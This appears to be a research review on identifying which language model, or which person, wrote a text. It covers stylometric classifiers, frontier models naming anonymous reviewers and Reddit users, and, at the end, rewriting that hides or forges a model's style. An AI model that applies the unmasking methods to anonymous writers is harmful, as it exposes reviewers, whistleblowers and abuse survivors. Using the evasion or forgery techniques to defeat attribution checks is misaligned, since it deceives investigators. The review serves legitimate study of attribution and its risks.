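| The full answer | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
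| Formatting only, with "xxx" in place of the text | 73.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Most of the signal is therefore in how often each model uses each word. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the others did, so the function words that separated Hamilton from Madison also help separate models. A far simpler classifier that weighs counts of single words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy. Its most useful phrases were mostly transitions and openings, such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. The first token of an answer alone gave about 50% accuracy.

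The sampling settings mattered much less. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five temperatures a model had used to write an answer, and it was right only 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This helps attribution, because an investigator rarely knows the settings.

Sun and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite all the answers. Accuracy was 91.4% on paraphrases, 91.8% on Chinese translations and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries. They conclude that the models differ in content as well as wording. The summaries are the best evidence for this, since little of the original wording can survive in them. The translations are weaker evidence despite the higher accuracy, because a translator may render "certainly" with the same Chinese word every time, preserving the original model's habit.

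These figures come from classifiers trained on rewritten text. Identifying the model is harder for an investigator who has only the models' ordinary answers to train on and doesn't know that the text has been rewritten.

### Which signals last longest

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, studied newer models and measured each kind of signal separately. They took one model from each of eight families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT. Each answered 799 open-ended prompts. The main classifier was logistic regression, which gives every feature a weight for each candidate and adds up the weighted features. Modarres and colleagues divided the prompts into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, in rotation, so the classifier never met a test prompt during training. They used four sets of features:

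- **Layout:** 25 measures of length, headings, lists, punctuation and repeated phrases.
- **Style:** vocabulary variety, word length, rates of function words, and sequences of parts of speech (such as adjective followed by noun).
- **Word choice:** weighted counts of up to 5,000 words and word pairs, and of up to 5,000 sequences of three to five characters.
- **Embedding:** the 1,536 numbers that an OpenAI embedding model produces for the answer, intended to represent its meaning.

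They then removed cues in steps, first cutting words from both ends of each answer (15 from each end of a typical one), which removes stock openings and closings. Next they removed headings, lists, bold type and other formatting, and finally punctuation, symbols and capital letters. Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase every answer, and in the harshest test they applied all the removal steps to the paraphrases. The table gives accuracy in percent; guessing would score 12.5.

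| Version of the text | Layout | Style | Word choice | Embedding | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| Ends cut | 48.8 | 58.9 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9 | 56.3 | 72.5 | 56.2 | 71.9 |
| Punctuation and capitals also removed | 25.6 | 49.6 | 67.8 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| Paraphrase | 48.1 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 71.9 |
| Paraphrase with all three removals | 23.1 | 41.8 | 53.9 | 41.9 | 55.9 |

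Accuracy from the layout features falls first, and has halved by the third removal. By then the text is a single string of lower-case words without punctuation, so these features can measure little except length and repetition.

Word choice remains useful longest partly because the three removals take out no words except those at the ends. The evidence is also spread over thousands of words and character sequences, so many remain when some are lost. Paraphrasing does replace words, and it lowers the score for this feature set by 12 points. It lowers the score for layout by only 4, because the paraphraser was told to keep the paragraphs and lists. The removals and paraphrasing have the largest effect together because each removes evidence that the other leaves in place.

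After the harshest treatment, accuracy was still 55.9%, more than four times the level of guessing. The paraphraser had to keep every name, number and example, and word counts can pick up a model's habitual choice of examples. But the classifier named the wrong model for 44% of the texts, which is far too many errors to support an accusation.

Removing formatting, punctuation and capitals cut the embedding's accuracy by about 10 points, even though it barely changes what a text means. Embeddings evidently record surface form as well as meaning. This matters for interpreting the earlier study, because a classifier's success with embeddings doesn't prove that it relies on meaning.

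Short texts are much harder to attribute. Modarres and colleagues repeated the harshest test on answers of at least 400 words. Accuracy was about 22% using only the first 50 words, 27% using only the last 50 and 50% using the whole answer.

### How accuracy drops as models become more alike

The eight models above came from different families. Modarres and colleagues also tested pairs of related models, using all four feature sets on the original answers. For each pair, guessing would be right half the time.

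| Pair | Relationship | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Same version, different sizes | 61.4% |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | Same version, different sizes | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | Different versions | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Same version, different sizes | 79.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Same family | 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | Teacher and student | 74.6% |
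| Gemma 2 27B and 2B | Teacher and student | 77.9% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | Teacher and student | 99.6% |

(The numbers with a B are sizes in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.)

An accuracy of 61% is almost useless for a single text, but errors on different texts can cancel out. If the errors were independent, the majority verdict on 101 answers from one of the two Llama models would be right about 99% of the time. Someone who can question a service repeatedly can therefore identify its model much more reliably than someone with one anonymous document, provided all the answers come from the same model.

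In the last three pairs, the student model was trained on the teacher's outputs, a process called distillation. The student and teacher were at least as easy to tell apart as most other pairs of related models. Modarres and colleagues conclude that distillation can itself leave a strong trace in a model's writing style.

The Mistral pair may be a special case. Layout features alone separated the two models with over 99% accuracy. After all three removals, these features measure little besides length and repetition, yet they still reached 98.4%. A full paraphrase, which should keep the length roughly the same but smooth out repetition, reduced their accuracy to 73.1% and the accuracy of all four feature sets together to 88.2%. This pattern would make sense if one of the models tended to repeat itself. Modarres and colleagues give no cause, but their detailed results label only the teacher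 "Instruct", so perhaps the student had not had the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and finish an answer properly. That training changes a model's writing a great deal. Sun and colleagues could distinguish between versions of one Qwen model with and without it 96.8% of the time. If this is the explanation, the 99.6% has little to do with distillation.

The finest comparison used LoRA, a cheap way to adapt a model by training a small add-on to its weights. If W₀ stands for the original weights and ΔW for the add-on, the adapted model's weights are

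W = W₀ + α · ΔW

where α sets the strength of the change. Modarres and colleagues trained add-ons for one Llama and one Qwen model on 1,200 mathematics problems and varied α in seven steps from 0.05 to 1. Using word choice, and averaging over all strengths, a classifier told the adapted model from the original with 60.2% accuracy for Llama and 70.5% for Qwen. Telling one strength from the next was nearly hopeless, at 51.5% and 56.5%. A company that lightly adapts someone else's model may therefore leave too little difference for anyone to see in a few answers.

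A model's style can depend more on its recent training data than on the base model it started from. Sun and colleagues trained two different base models, from the Llama and Gemma families, on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also trained two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. For this reason, style has become evidence in disputes over whether one company copied another's model.

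### New prompts, tasks and languages

Sun and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on models' answers to one collection of prompts could also tell the models apart by their answers to another. With four small open models and four collections, accuracy stayed between 88% and 99%.

Modarres and colleagues found larger drops in accuracy. They trained on three sets of prompts and tested on a fourth, rotating through all four, and accuracy averaged 75.5%. It was 84.2% and 81.4% on two sets drawn from the same source, where the classifier had already trained on similar prompts, and about 68% on the other two.

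One of those harder sets contained 40 prompts for each of five tasks. The classifier was right for 95% of answers that gave arguments or advice, 88% of stories and 85% of explanations, but only 39% of texts that combined supplied notes and 36% of rewrites of a supplied passage. When the user provides the content, a model makes fewer choices of its own, which leaves fewer habits to measure. People often use models to edit or summarise existing text, and a test on essays and stories will overstate how well attribution works on the resulting text.

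Identifying the model is easier when every candidate does the same task. Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight answers to a prompt and subtracted this average from each one, which removes what the answers have in common. Accuracy rose to 49% on rewrites and 53% on combined notes. But an investigator needs the original prompt and access to every candidate to do this.

The habits also appear in other languages. With translated prompts, classifiers trained and tested in the same language scored 86.4% on Persian answers and 83.6% on Chinese ones. Classifiers trained in one language and tested in another did much worse. Modarres and colleagues left out word choice, which can't carry over between scripts, and classifiers using the remaining features scored 39.0% from English to Chinese and 19.7% from Persian to English. A classifier for attributing Persian text is therefore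 best trained on Persian samples.

### Books, and models that are not on the list

Longer texts should be easier to attribute, and books are the longest texts that people commonly pass off as their own. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GhostWriteBench, a collection of 325 books by ten models, averaging 49,000 words each. Each model wrote an outline and then the book in segments, working from the outline, the previous segment and a running summary. The researchers cut 1,500 tokens from each end of every book because titles and similar text there could reveal which model wrote it.

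They also propose a method called TRACE. It uses the small, old model GPT-2 as a measuring instrument:

1. Run the book through GPT-2 and record its next-token probabilities at each point.
2. Measure how uncertain GPT-2 is at each point by the entropy of those probabilities, H = −Σ p · log p. With base-2 logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1, while a 99% favourite and one 1% rival give about 0.08.
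3. Pair each entropy with the next one and plot all the pairs on a 50-by-50 map. A book with many predictable stretches has a dense patch in the low corner.
4. Compare the map with those of books by known models, and choose the model with the most similar map. If even that one is not similar enough, answer "none of these".

TRACE does not need access to the suspected models' internals. It also ignores which words a text uses, so it depends less on the text's topic than methods that count words do.

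Shetty and colleagues tested the method on familiar genres, on new genres, and on books by a model left out of training, for which the right answer is "none of these". They scored each test with macro-F1, where a perfect score is 1. It combines the share of a model's texts that the method finds with the share of attributions to that model that are correct, then averages over the models. These results are for models with 10 to 35 training books each.

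| Method | Familiar genres | New genres | Unlisted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram classifier (short sequences of characters and parts of speech) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| DeTeCtive (neural network) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| TRACE, first way of comparing maps | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| TRACE, second way of comparing maps | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

The old-fashioned n-gram classifier did as well as any other method when the author was among the candidate models, and it did best on new genres. TRACE did better when training books were scarce. With three to five books per model, its second version scored 0.67 on familiar genres and 0.49 on new ones, while the n-gram classifier scored 0.40 and 0.20.

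No method handled unlisted models well. The scores varied widely with the choice of training models (the n-gram classifier's 0.28 has a standard deviation of 0.35), so the ranking in the last column is uncertain. TRACE's first version almost always identified books by DeepSeek and Claude as coming from unlisted models, but it usually attributed Qwen3-Max's books to another model. Some neural classifiers tended to choose a relative of the missing model, such as GPT-5.1 for a book by GPT-4.1.

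The threshold was part of the problem. On an equal mix of books by listed and unlisted models, the area under the curve was 92% for TRACE and 90% for the n-gram classifier, so both tended to give unlisted models lower scores. But the thresholds, which Shetty and colleagues had set in advance using books by listed models, were often in the wrong place. An investigator would have the same difficulty, since nobody can tune a threshold on a model they don't know about.

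TRACE works best on texts of at least 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 words), and adapting it to shorter texts is an open problem. Its performance also varies by language. In *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for the same task, Italian books in new genres produced maps close to those of the Italian training examples, but the maps of Spanish and Chinese books were clearly separated from theirs.

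### Program code

Classifiers can identify which model wrote a piece of code, even though a programming language restricts a writer more than English does. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Cherif and colleagues (2025) had eight models write 32,000 C programs. Their classifier, built from an existing network trained on code, identified the source among five models with 95.4% accuracy and distinguished GPT-4.1 from its close relative GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy.

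The strongest cue was the comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. In one example, GPT-4o explained two lines of a five-line program and GPT-4.1 explained none. Removing all comments reduced the five-way accuracy of BERT, a standard network, from 92.7% to 85.5%. Measures of a program's structure, such as how deeply its loops nest, hardly affected the simpler classifiers. Anyone can delete comments in seconds, and because comments are ordinary prose, part of the 92.7% comes from attributing text rather than code. The 85.5% is therefore a better measure of attribution from the code itself.

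The tasks were also repetitive. Bisztray and colleagues made 4,000 of them from 300 templates by changing details such as the size of a list to be sorted, so each model answered each template about 13 times. A random split would put near-copies of the same task in both the training and test sets. They also tried the classifier on new prompts, and it identified GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with 99% and 100% confidence, but those figures don't measure its accuracy on a large test.

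In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) used 50,000 programs from 20 models and found that attribution still worked after they removed comments and mangled the code with automatic tools. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) trains a network to separate what a program does from how it is written, then attributes the program from the writing style alone. This addresses the risk that a classifier learns tasks instead of styles.

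### Why the headline figures cannot be compared

Other studies report results as good as these or better. Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025) work for Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, they combined three classifiers and counted a verdict only when all three agreed. In *Synergizing Stylometrics with Semantics*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined 140 measures of style with a neural network and included human writers among the candidates.

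| Study | Candidates | Texts | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitton and colleagues | 4 families | English texts | 99.9% precision when three classifiers agree |
| Sun and colleagues | 5 models | Chat answers, up to 512 tokens | 97.1% accuracy |
| Lu and colleagues | 6 models and people | Wikipedia texts | 0.956 macro-F1 |
| Bisztray and colleagues | 5 models | C programs | 95.4% accuracy |
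| Tihanyi and colleagues | 20 models | JavaScript programs | 88.5% accuracy |
| Modarres and colleagues | 8 models | Chat answers | 81.4% accuracy |
| Shetty and colleagues | 10 models | Books, familiar genres | 0.81 macro-F1 for TRACE |

The accuracies in this table don't rank the methods, because they also depend on the candidate models. On the same kind of program, Tihanyi and colleagues reported an accuracy of 95.8% with five candidates, 94.6% with ten and 88.5% with twenty. The choice of candidates matters even more than the number, as the pairs of Llama models show.

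The classifier and the amount of training text could explain much of the gap between Sun and colleagues' 97.1% and Modarres and colleagues' 81.4%. On Sun and colleagues' answers from five models, accuracy fell to 91.1% when the older BERT replaced LLM2vec, and to 85.5% with simple word counts. Modarres and colleagues reached 80.1% using word choice and a similar classifier, although they had eight candidate models and a sixteenth as many training answers per model. These results give no sign that the newer models are harder to tell apart.

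A classifier will use any difference between the models' texts, including their subjects. Giving every model the same prompts helps prevent it from identifying models by subject. Each prompt and all its variations should also be kept together in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier can't rely on having seen the models' answers to the same prompt in training.

The measures differ too. The 99.9% from Bitton and colleagues is the share of attributions that were correct, excluding the 1.06% of texts on which their classifiers disagreed. The classifiers also had to name only the model's family, so confusing two Claude models would not count as an error. Leaving out doubtful cases is sensible when a wrong accusation would do serious harm, but it makes the result look better in comparison with the accuracy of a classifier that has to label every text.

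A classifier's results depend most on whether the true author is one of the models it was trained on. Sun and colleagues left Grok out of training and then tested their classifier on Grok's answers. The classifier had no "none of these" option, and it attributed 82.8% of the answers to ChatGPT. The Copyleaks system could abstain when its three classifiers disagreed, and they disagreed on 99.3% of texts by phi-4 and all texts by Grok-1, two models absent from the training data.

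A classifier that always names a model from its list will be wrong about every text from an unlisted model. If it is 97% accurate on listed models and half of an investigator's texts come from unlisted ones, its overall accuracy is about 48%. Its closed-set score doesn't include these errors because it is measured only on texts from listed models.

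## Asking frontier models who wrote a text

Anyone can paste a text into a general-purpose language model and ask who wrote it. Unlike a trained classifier, the model has no fixed list of candidates, and its training data covers much of the web, including text by well-known people and by other models.

Early attempts to ask ChatGPT whether it had written a text went badly because it had no way to check and guessed instead. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, n8programs recalls an assistant professor at the University of San Francisco who advised colleagues to paste student work into ChatGPT and ask "Did you write this?" The professor later wrote a blog post about the number of false positives.

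Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested whether frontier models, the most capable ones available, now guess better. They gave each model one text and one instruction, with no web search, candidate list or writing samples. Asking a general model to do a task from an instruction alone is called zero-shot prompting. In one version of the instruction, they asked whether a person or an AI wrote the text, in another which AI, and in a third which person. In every version, the model had to list its observations with quotations, weigh them, name the deciding factor and put a number on its answer.

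One of the researchers, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram Labs, which also gave the project free credits. This connection matters little for the main comparison, because it found that general models do as well as Pangram's product. It matters more in the tests that treat Pangram's labels as ground truth.

### Human or AI

The first test used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including peer reviews, student essays, news and fiction. Like IdeaLens, it had separate questions for who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. Each answer could be a person or an AI, which gives four combinations. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over the four, so the 50 stories that people wrote from AI ideas count as much as the 16,149 documents in which AI supplied both the ideas and the prose.

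They did not score Pangram on human ideas in AI prose, because the datasets count any text edited by a model as AI prose, even if the model changed only 2% of the words, while Pangram applies that label only after heavier editing. To make the comparison fair, the prose column below leaves out this combination for every system.

| System | Prose accuracy | Ideas accuracy | Human texts flagged as AI prose |
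|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 88.7% | 0.10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.0% | 88.6% | 0.01% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.0% | 90.2% | 0.10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86.7% | 81.3% | 2.15% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 97.6% | – | 0.00% |
| IdeaLens | – | 87.1% | – |

The last column comes from 9,687 English texts by people. Carbon flagged one and Pangram none, a difference too small to show which is better. Pangram's true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. The researchers had removed 2,002 human documents, mostly because machine translation might have altered them, so these rates apply to clean English text.

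The ability is new. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) judged both the prose and the ideas correctly 27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing on two yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.2 (December 2025) reached 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) reached 91%. Across 61 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with a general index of capability, which suggests that the skill comes with general ability and needs no special training.

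Desai and colleagues conclude that Granta, which asked Claude about a prize-winning story, "was not naive, but just a few months early". Accuracy did improve within a few months. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, labelled the prose correctly for 84% of the sample, though that is still too unreliable to support an accusation.

The wording of the question also matters. In a trial on about 5,500 documents, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly attributed the ideas to AI in 22.9% of human texts when given only a bare question. The rate fell to 2.2% when the prompt included definitions and required structured reasons. With either prompt, it wrongly attributed the prose to AI in about 3% of human texts. The error rates in the table may therefore not hold for a casual question typed into a chat window.

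Because the datasets are public, the models' training data may include these documents. The researchers checked this in two ways. On 200 stories that appeared after the training cutoffs of Opus 5.5 and Sol, both models scored within 3.4 percentage points of their results on the older fiction. In the second check, five models judged 1,000 news articles and op-eds from November 10 and 11, 2026. The four strongest agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of them.

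The first check is good evidence that memory does not explain the results. The second is harder to interpret because nobody knew for certain who had written the articles. The four models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human, far more than in the main test. Either the models make more mistakes on current news or Pangram misses some AI articles, and comparing the detectors' verdicts can't show which. The near-zero false positive rate is well supported for older English text but not yet for newly published text.

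### Naming the lab and the model

For the second question, 34 models from 11 labs wrote 2,542 stories, news articles and op-eds from the same sets of prompts. Five models then tried to name the model that wrote each text.

| Model answering | Right lab, texts by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | Right lab, texts by the other eight labs | Right exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
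| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The first column gives the share of each lab's texts that a model recognised, so its near-perfect figures don't show how often the model's verdicts were right. Fable 5.2 was right 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% of the time when it named OpenAI. It attributed many texts by other labs' models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, to those two. As with accusations of AI use, how often a verdict is right depends on the mix of texts. If only the three big labs were possible sources, nearly every verdict would be right. When other sources are possible, the answer "Anthropic" means that the text is by Claude or by something that writes like it.

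Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts written by the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of the 1,792 texts written by models released in 2026. For the newer models, it usually named an older model from the same lab.

Desai and colleagues explain this by exposure. A model can learn what another model's writing looks like only from text in its own training data, and text by and about a new model takes time to build up on the web. Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026, so it can't contain anything by GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in September. Yet Fable 5.2 named OpenAI as the source of all of Sol's texts. The writing style of a lab's models evidently carries over from one version to the next, which is why the lab is much easier to name than the version.

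The cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5.2 also failed on models from early 2026. A few months of web text may be too little to learn from, or people who post AI text may rarely say which version wrote it. Limited exposure could also explain the weak results for the other eight labs, whose models people use less. Copying between labs is another possible cause, and both may contribute.

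Trained classifiers are better suited to new versions, because an investigator can collect samples and train one on the day a model comes out. Zero-shot prompting does better across languages. Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of op-eds written by the big three labs' models in seven languages other than English, including Hindi and Japanese, while the trained classifiers in the previous section did badly on languages they hadn't been trained on.

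### Lab profiles and the reasons models give

Every answer came with reasons, so the researchers could collect the stylistic habits the models attributed to each lab. They split the explanations into single observations, more than 288,000 from the first four models they ran, and used Opus 5.5 to group the ones that described the same habit. They included a habit in a lab's profile only if a model cited it much more often for that lab than for any other. The three strongest models gave largely the same descriptions.

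| Lab | Habits of writing | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT) | Aphorisms; hedged claims; pointing out gaps in the evidence instead of inventing details | Curly quotation marks; no comma before the last item of a list |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Fair treatment of opposing views; dry wit; quiet endings | Spaces around dashes |
| Google (Gemini) | Stacked adjectives and intensifiers; clichés; invented sources and quotations in news articles | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

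Profiles like these are useful because they give readers who can't inspect a neural network something they can check, such as spaced dashes. But the profiles may not be faithful, meaning that the reasons a model writes out may not reflect the computation behind its answer.

Two findings support taking the models' reasons seriously. Asking for reasons changed the answers, as the fall in Sol's false positives showed, and different models give similar reasons. In the human-or-AI test, Desai and colleagues compared the explanations of three models in pairs. On prose, each pair gave the same verdict on 96% or 97% of documents and cited much the same evidence, with an overlap score of 0.74 to 0.81 out of 1. The overlap in the factors they labeled decisive was lower, at 0.63 to 0.68. But agreement shows only that the features are present in the text, because two models could cite the same clichés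 and both base their verdicts on something else.

A better test is to change the feature that a model cites and see whether the verdict changes. The researchers did this for dates, which Opus 5.5 cited in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, arguing that the text was older than language models. When they changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, no more than four of its verdicts on prose or on ideas changed, about as many as when it judged the same text again. The date therefore doesn't seem to explain why, on texts that AI had written from human ideas, its accuracy on prose was only 35% when it made this argument, compared with 80% otherwise. Opus 5.5 seems often to have used the date to justify a verdict that it would have reached anyway. The new dates had more effect on DeepSeek's model, changing 30 of its 190 verdicts on ideas, compared with 11 on a rerun.

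The explanations can also sound expert when the answer is unreliable. In the lab test, GPT-6.1 Sol named OpenAI or Anthropic for 93% of texts, and it cited the traits it attributed to GPT more often for other labs' texts than for GPT's.

The labs' styles differ measurably, regardless of how the models describe them. The researchers ran a version of Burrows' Delta on the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation and layout. In stories, news and op-eds, every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own lab. Some of the evidence therefore lies in the rates of common words, which a reader would hardly notice, so a list of visible habits may be accurate but omit much of what identifies the model that wrote a text. Someone who has to defend an attribution is best off treating the model's reasons as leads to check in the text, not as a record of how it decided.

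### Naming the person

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 125 words of an unpublished essay, and it listed her as the most likely author, according to *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reports that Piper had been testing new models this way for some time, and Opus 4.7 was the first to get every text right. The Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle then tried the opening of an unpublished novel, and Claude needed 1,132 words to name her.

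Both have published a lot under their own names. Desai and colleagues tested a much wider range of writers, using 18,677 texts of six kinds. They used either private texts whose authors had never been publicly identified or texts that appeared after the models' training cutoffs, so no model could have memorised the answers.

| Texts | Number | Named by Fable 5.2 | Named by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
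| Reviews for the ICML 2020 conference (private) | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% |
| Reviews contributed by six researchers (private) | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% |
| Signed reviews in open-review journals | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% |
| Research papers on language processing (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% |
| Reddit comments of at least 200 words | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% |

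The result for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is the most striking. The 3,342 ICML reviewers in this set wrote on the understanding that authors would never learn their names. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers and a program co-chair of the 2020 conference, had ethics approval to study the reviews. He ran this part alone and did not show the reviews to the other researchers.

ICML also publishes a list of its reviewers, which anyone could use to try to identify them. Adding the 3,672 names on that list to the instruction raised Fable 5.2's accuracy on 2,000 of the reviews from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84% because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. People are far worse than language models at this kind of task. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), researchers picking a paper's author from a few candidates in the same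 field were right 11% of the time, while language models were right 42% of the time.

Some of these identifications rely on a text's content rather than its style. Fable 5.2 attributed one review in a Nature journal to the economist Caspar Kaiser partly because the reviewer had written "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher". It also named 80% of the journal reviewers who cited their own papers, but only 17% of the rest.

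Topic alone explains little of the success with reviews. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28% from the review itself (leaving out reviews that Pangram labelled as AI). Topic explains much more for research papers. In a small set of 34 papers, Opus 5.5 named a co-author for 53% from the title and abstract, and for 76% from the full text.

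Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the content, so it gives a rough idea of how much style contributes. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to make the author's style harder to recognise. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to 16% on the six researchers' reviews and from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, but only from 35% to 31% on papers. Wording seems to matter more for identifying who wrote a review than who wrote a paper, because a paper's subject and methods survive the rewriting.

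### Who is recognisable

Whether a model can name a writer depends mainly on how much of that person's writing it has seen. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the user behind 2% of comments by people who had not posted in that forum from June 2025 to May 2026, 13% for those with up to 50 posts in that period, and 69% for those with more than 500. It also identified who wrote all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, and 4% of stories by writers with no profile there.

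Accuracy also varied by forum. Fable 5.2 correctly named the user behind 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++ and 13% in one about anthropology. Some of this accuracy may come from informed guessing, since always naming a small forum's best-known regular will sometimes be right. A few prolific users also raise the overall figure of 31%, which drops to 24% when averaged over users instead of comments.

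Nobody outside the labs can look up how much of a person's writing is in the training data, so Desai and colleagues gave models only a name or username and asked them to rate their familiarity with it from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 76% of ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and of none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings were a better predictor of which accounts it could identify than the accounts' posting activity. Anyone can ask a model to rate their own name to get an idea of their risk of being identified from their writing.

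Longer reasoning helps a model identify writers it rates as only a little familiar, so a low familiarity rating doesn't guarantee that it will fail. Fable 5.2 gave that rating to 19 of the Reddit accounts, and its accuracy on them rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest. Its accuracy on very familiar accounts was about 90% at every setting.

### How far to trust a name

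The models stated a confidence with each answer. On the signed and recent texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right, so it is underconfident. Only about nine of its roughly 3,100 answers gave the wrong name with a confidence of at least 80%. DeepSeek's model stated an average confidence of 43% but was right only 5% of the time, so a model's stated confidence is only useful once someone has checked it against that model's accuracy.

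Repeating the question also helps show which answers are more likely to be right. Fable 5.2 judged 1,240 Reddit comments five times each and gave the same name every time for 404 of them. It was right on 310 of those (77%), compared with about 31% overall. When its answer changed between runs, it usually changed from one wrong name to another.

These results make a name given by Fable 5.2 a strong lead, but not enough evidence to accuse anyone. Of the answers with a confidence of 25% or more, about one in eight named the wrong person. The error rate could be higher in a real investigation, because a model can hardly name an author who has published almost nothing, and can at most offer someone better known with similar interests.

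A text can also be a forgery. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of 565 Reddit users, giving it only each username and forum. It rated 166 of these users as familiar and had also identified them from real comments. For 74 of those 166, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real person. The knowledge that lets a model name a writer evidently also helps it imitate that writer, though the test didn't measure whether the imitations would fool human readers.

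### The cost to anonymity

Models can probably recognise both a lab's style and a person's because they have been exposed to a great deal of text. Recognising a lab's style helps to show who is responsible for a text, but recognising a person's can expose people who had good reasons not to sign, such as a reviewer who rejects a powerful colleague's paper, a whistleblower, or a survivor of abuse writing under a pseudonym. This risk is growing quickly. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released less than two months after Opus 5.5, named the user behind nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5 did. A determined searcher could also add other tools. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) combined language models with web search and pools of candidates.

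For now, the risk of being identified falls mostly on people who have written a lot in public. Given 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it, Opus 5.5 named none of the authors. People who are exposed can do little about it, because deleting old posts does not remove them from existing models.

Rewriting a text with AI only partly hides who wrote it, and works least well for the best-known writers. Opus 5.5 named the right author for 32 of 34 stories by writers it rated very familiar, and for 27 or 28 of them after rewriting. Having AI write the whole text hides a person much better. Pangram labelled 770 of the 1,559 journal reviews as AI-generated, and the models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those. However, detectors will probably flag such a review as AI-written.

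Companies could train their models to refuse such questions, but at present refusals depend on how someone reaches the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through the programming interface for developers, and for 323 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In a separate trial with 500 comments and a plain one-line question, it named somebody for 296 through the programming interface and for 34 through Claude Code. When it refused, its most common stated reason was the harm of naming the wrong person.

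## Rewriting that hides or forges a model's style

Most of the tests so far used text that nobody had altered to mislead an investigator. Some researchers paraphrased the text, but only to measure how much of the signal survived, and usually most of it did. Someone who wants to deceive an investigator will rewrite a text either to hide which model wrote it (evasion) or to imitate another model's style (forgery).

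Evasion succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while forgery succeeds only if it assigns the text to one chosen model. A student who runs an AI essay through a humanizer needs only evasion, because the detector just has to miss it. A reseller that charges for an expensive model while running a cheap one needs forgery, because a customer who tests the answers will check whether they are attributed to the expensive model.

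Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, measured both. Suppose that model S wrote a text, that the forger wants it to pass as the work of model T, and that a classifier gives the rewritten text the label L. Over many texts:

evasion rate = P(L ≠ S)

forgery rate = P(L = T)

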